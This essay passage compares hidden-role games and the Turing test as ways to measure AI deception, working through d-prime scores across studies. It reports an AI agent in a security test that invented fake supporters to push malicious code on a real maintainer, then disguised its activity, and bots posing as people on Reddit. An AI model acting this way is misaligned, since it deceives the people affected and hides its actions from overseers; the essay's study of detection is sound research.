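The researchers report that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments, and conclude that bots could blend into online communities. This is weaker evidence than a detection rate, because nobody asked the users whether they suspected AI, and some may have had doubts they didn't mention.

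The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports both sides. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without asking. They noted that OpenAI had instead tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving its users.

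The moderators also published the university's reply, which said that its ethics commission had formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university then said the researchers would not publish the results, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

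Unlike the players in laboratory games, the Reddit users never gave consent, but iAfrica reports that the models were falsely told in their instructions that the users had consented. If so, the models were in much the same position as a player in Werewolf, because their prompt implied that everyone had agreed to take part.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

In July 2026, an agent deceived people without being told to. *Incident Report*, published in August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the incident, which happened during a test of hacking skills. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network and had open internet access to download tools. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

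One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

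This case partly answers the objection about following instructions. Like every wolf, the agent had a goal, but the task's rules did not make deceiving strangers an accepted way to reach it. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

The objection still has some force, because AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it was closer to a player in a game. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

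The incident also does not show how common such behaviour is. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one agent took most of them in a single sustained effort.

The maintainer could reject the code without knowing whether the people vouching for it existed, but a Reddit user had no comparable way to check whether a stranger was really a trauma counsellor. AISI's staff discovered the incident through a network traffic alert, not through anything the agent wrote. The alert showed that data was leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the agent had contacted real people, and AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped it from succeeding.

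## How does this setting compare with the Turing test?

The maintainer who rejected the agent's code didn't need to know who or what had sent it, whereas an interrogator in a Turing test has to decide which of two witnesses is human.

In the Turing test, identifying the machine also identifies the liar, because the machine has to pass itself off as a person while the human witness only has to convince the interrogator of the truth. In one experiment for *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria paid the interrogator and the human witness a bonus if the interrogator chose correctly, so both people had a reason to expose the bot. In half of the conversations, they instructed the bot never to admit to being an AI.

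An honest machine can't win a Turing test. If the interrogator asks whether it is a bot, a truthful answer ends the game. In Mafia, a machine can admit that it is a machine and still win as a bystander by helping to vote out the killers.

| | Turing test with two witnesses | Hidden-role game in a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | Which witness is the machine | Who holds the deceptive role and, without full disclosure, who is a machine |
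| Who has a motive to mislead | The machine | Players in the deceptive role, human or machine, and sometimes good players such as Merlin |
| The judge | An outsider who asks questions | Another player, who may also be a deceiver |
| The judge's decision | Which witness is human | Whom to vote out, or whom to trust on a mission |
| Ground truth | What each witness is | Each player's role, but not which messages are lies |
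| Chance level | 50% | 29% for a bystander's first vote in an eight-player game with two mafia |
| If the machine succeeds | These judges took it for a person | Its side won, perhaps because of a teammate |
| If the machine fails | The other witness seemed more human | The group saw through it, distrusted it as a machine, or simply outplayed its side |

When people are told which player is the machine, they no longer have to identify it, as they would in a Turing test, but they still have to detect each player's role. In Xu and colleagues' Werewolf games, for example, people knew which player was the machine but still had to work out who the werewolves were.

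RogueAI falls between the two columns, because its player questions two witnesses but is looking for the liar rather than the machine. Candussio and colleagues contrast it with a well-known riddle about two guardians, one of whom always lies. You can solve the riddle with a single question by asking either guardian what the other would say. RogueAI's guilty agent can choose when to lie, so no single question exposes it. Players asked what the other agent would say, or something similar, in about 7% of games and did no better than other players.

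The prompts also told both agents that the detective would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty. So the truthful agent had as much reason to be persuasive as the liar, just as both witnesses in a Turing test want the interrogator to judge them to be human.

### Putting the scores on one scale

People correctly named the machine 59.6% of the time in the Mafia games and the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time in RogueAI. These scores are not directly comparable because the Mafia players chose from about seven candidates and the RogueAI players chose from two. The statistic d′ ("d-prime"), which Bond and DePaulo used for lie detection, accounts for this difference.

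Suppose a number represents how machine-like each player in a Mafia game seems to an observer. The numbers for people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and the machine's number follows one with a mean of d′. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The observer accuses the player with the highest number.

If the machine's number is *x*, the probability that a particular person's number is lower is Φ(*x*), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *x*. With *m* options, all *m* − 1 people have to come out lower. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives the probability of a correct answer:

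P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. If d′ is 0, the machine makes the same impression as everybody else, and P is 1 ÷ *m*, the chance level.

With two options, the formula simplifies to P = Φ(d′ ÷ √2). For RogueAI's players, with "deceptive" in place of "machine-like", this gives

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.566) ≈ 0.24.

There is no such shortcut for seven options, but *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) lists the values. A score of 59% corresponds to a d′ of 1.53 and a score of 60% to 1.56, so the Mafia players' d′ was about 1.55. The size of the games varied, and d′ would be about 1.45 with six options and 1.63 with eight. An observer with a d′ of 1.55 choosing between two candidates would be right about 86% of the time.

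The next table adds results from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test.

| Task | Machine | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the machine in a Mafia game | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6% | 1.55 |
| Turing test | GPT-4o without persona | 79% | 1.14 |
| Turing test | ELIZA | 77% | 1.04 |
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | 0.51 |
| Find the deceptive agent in RogueAI | GPT-4.1 | 56.6% | 0.24 |
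| Turing test | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 44% | −0.21 |
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | −0.87 |

A negative d′ means that the machine seemed more human than the person did.

Studies in which the judge meets one witness at a time need a different formula. Knoblauch, in *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, the manual page for a piece of statistical software, gives it as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

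where *H* is the share of machines that judges call machines and *F* is the share of people they call machines. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. *H* is therefore 46% and *F* is 33%, which gives a d′ of 0.34. Despite the paper's title, the interrogators could distinguish GPT-4 from a person slightly.

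### Why the table is not a ranking

Anyone who has used both ELIZA and Llama-3.1-8B would expect Llama to be better at passing as human. The table shows the reverse, but the test conditions differed. The Mafia players had a whole game to compare the agent with half a dozen people writing in the same chat, while the Turing test interrogators had five minutes and one person for comparison. The agent also wasn't told to claim to be human.

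Unlike the other scores, RogueAI's measures how well judges detect deception rather than machines. A lower d′ in RogueAI doesn't show that lies are harder to detect than machines, because the models, prompts and judges also differed.

The formula's assumptions also fit a group chat badly. Knoblauch notes that it treats the judge's impressions of the candidates as independent. In a Mafia game, one player's joke about a bot can change how everyone else reads the next message, and several people may then give the same answer for the same reason.

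Even with the same model and prompt, the detection rate can depend heavily on the test format. Rahimov and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to imitate a person. When 41 people each chatted with it for two minutes, 44% identified it as an AI. When 31 others had five minutes to compare it with a real person, 71% correctly picked out the AI. The researchers conclude that the second test is more robust.

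However, the second group may not have been any better at telling machines from people. Everyone in the two-minute test was talking to the machine, so we don't know how often those judges would have called a real person a machine. If the rate were about 17%, their d′ would have been 0.78, the same as in the longer test. The longer test also added a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for correct answers, so even a real improvement could have several causes.

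### When identity leaks into role judgements

When a group distrusts machines in general, d′ can measure how well the group tells guilty machines from innocent ones. Suppose that every game of Mafia has eight players, one of whom is mafia. Seven of the players are always people, and the eighth is a machine in half of the games and a person in the other half. These invented results show how often the group votes out the eighth player first.

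| The player is | Out first when mafia | Out first when bystander | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | 40% | 35% | 5 points | 0.13 |
| A person | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.76 |

The group catches the guilty machine more often than the guilty person, but the machine's much lower d′ shows that its role is better hidden. The last column is calculated by treating the group as a single judge and using the formula for one witness at a time.

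We can also ask how often the group is right when it votes this player out first. Any given player is mafia in one game out of eight, or 12.5% of the time. For a person, the share of these first votes that catch a mafia member is

(0.125 × 0.30) ÷ (0.125 × 0.30 + 0.875 × 0.10) = 30%.

For the machine it is only 14%, barely better than picking a player at random.

The machine's role was well hidden, but that didn't help it here. Players voted it out more often than they would have voted out a person in either role, and when it was a bystander, this wasted its own side's vote. The small difference between its rates in the two roles doesn't show skill at lying, since it comes from the group's general suspicion of the machine. A machine that blended in could have the same five-point difference if the group voted it out first in 15% of games as mafia and 10% as a bystander. Researchers therefore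 need to report both rates as well as the difference.

Eckhaus and colleagues recorded votes during their Mafia games and asked afterwards which player was the machine, so it is possible to check whether people voted against the player they thought was the machine. But their agent was probably mafia in too few of the 21 games to compare how the group treated it in each role.

### Is it a modified Turing test?

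Milkowski and Weninger propose a "modified Turing test" in which people and agents try to deceive each other and detect deception. Candussio and colleagues make a fuller case for revising the test. They argue that it worked because fluent conversation used to be a rare sign of thought. Now that fluent text is everywhere, they say, the useful question is whether we can trust a dialogue partner.

Turing's original proposal compares a machine with the person whose place it takes. A mixed group also allows this kind of comparison, because an experimenter can fill the same Mafia seat with a person in some games and a machine in others. This provides a human benchmark for each role, which RogueAI lacks because no person ever plays the liar.

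However, the Turing test is an awkward model to follow because researchers don't agree on what counts as passing. By the usual standard, a machine passes if interrogators are right no more than about 70% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, which they attribute to Jones and Bergen. It requires interrogators to choose the machine as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 without a persona would meet the usual standard, since interrogators were right 64% of the time, but it failed the stricter one.

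Oddly, a machine can pass the stricter standard because the study is small. If judges choose it in 3 games out of 10, the result is compatible with a true rate of 50%, so the machine passes. If they choose it in 30 games out of 100, it fails.

Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a machine should never score above 50%, and that a higher score means the experimenters ran the test badly. A perfect copy of a person would score 50%, but a machine can score higher by sounding the way judges expect a person to sound. GPT-4.5's 73% may therefore be due more to those expectations than to any fault in the experiment.

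The verdict can also depend on who the judges are. GPT-4.5 without a persona would fail the 70% standard with the undergraduates, who were right 72% of the time, and pass it with the Prolific workers, who were right 58% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the interrogators chose ELIZA, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign that something was wrong with the set-up. They also point out that nobody earned a bonus for a correct answer, and they cite a study by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time.

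Judges may also improve with practice. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for testing AI copies of particular people, treats the Turing-test results as evidence only of a general likeness to humans in short text chats with strangers. It notes that experienced judges detected machines better in earlier work, though experience with chatbots did not consistently help in the three-party test. Similarly, in hidden-role games such as Avalon, an agent that fools novices may not fool people who play every week.

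The oldest complaint about the Turing test is that it rewards mimicry rather than intelligence. *Identity from the Outside* reports that judges in an earlier online test gave linguistic style as the reason for 35% of their verdicts and social or emotional traits for 27%, though their stated reasons may not be what swayed them. In UC San Diego's account of the three-party test, Benjamin Bergen similarly says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

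A hidden-role game measures a broader range of abilities than the Turing test, since a player has to track who knows what and plan several moves ahead. But it isn't a test of general intelligence. GRAIL, for example, usually beat other agents at Avalon even without using the conversation.

Success at either test is also poor evidence of a dishonest character, because the machine is doing what the experimenter set it up to do. Failure doesn't show that a machine is safe, because a different prompt can change the result. Judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 36% of the time with one prompt and 73% with another. A machine that loses at Mafia because it sounds like a machine might mislead people quite well if it were told to write shorter messages.

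The name "modified Turing test" fits best when players don't know who is a machine and a machine can hold either role. Players then have to judge who is a machine, as in Turing's test, and also who is lying, so an experimenter can see whether one judgment distorts the other. The name is misleading when everyone knows which players are machines, because no machine is trying to pass as human.
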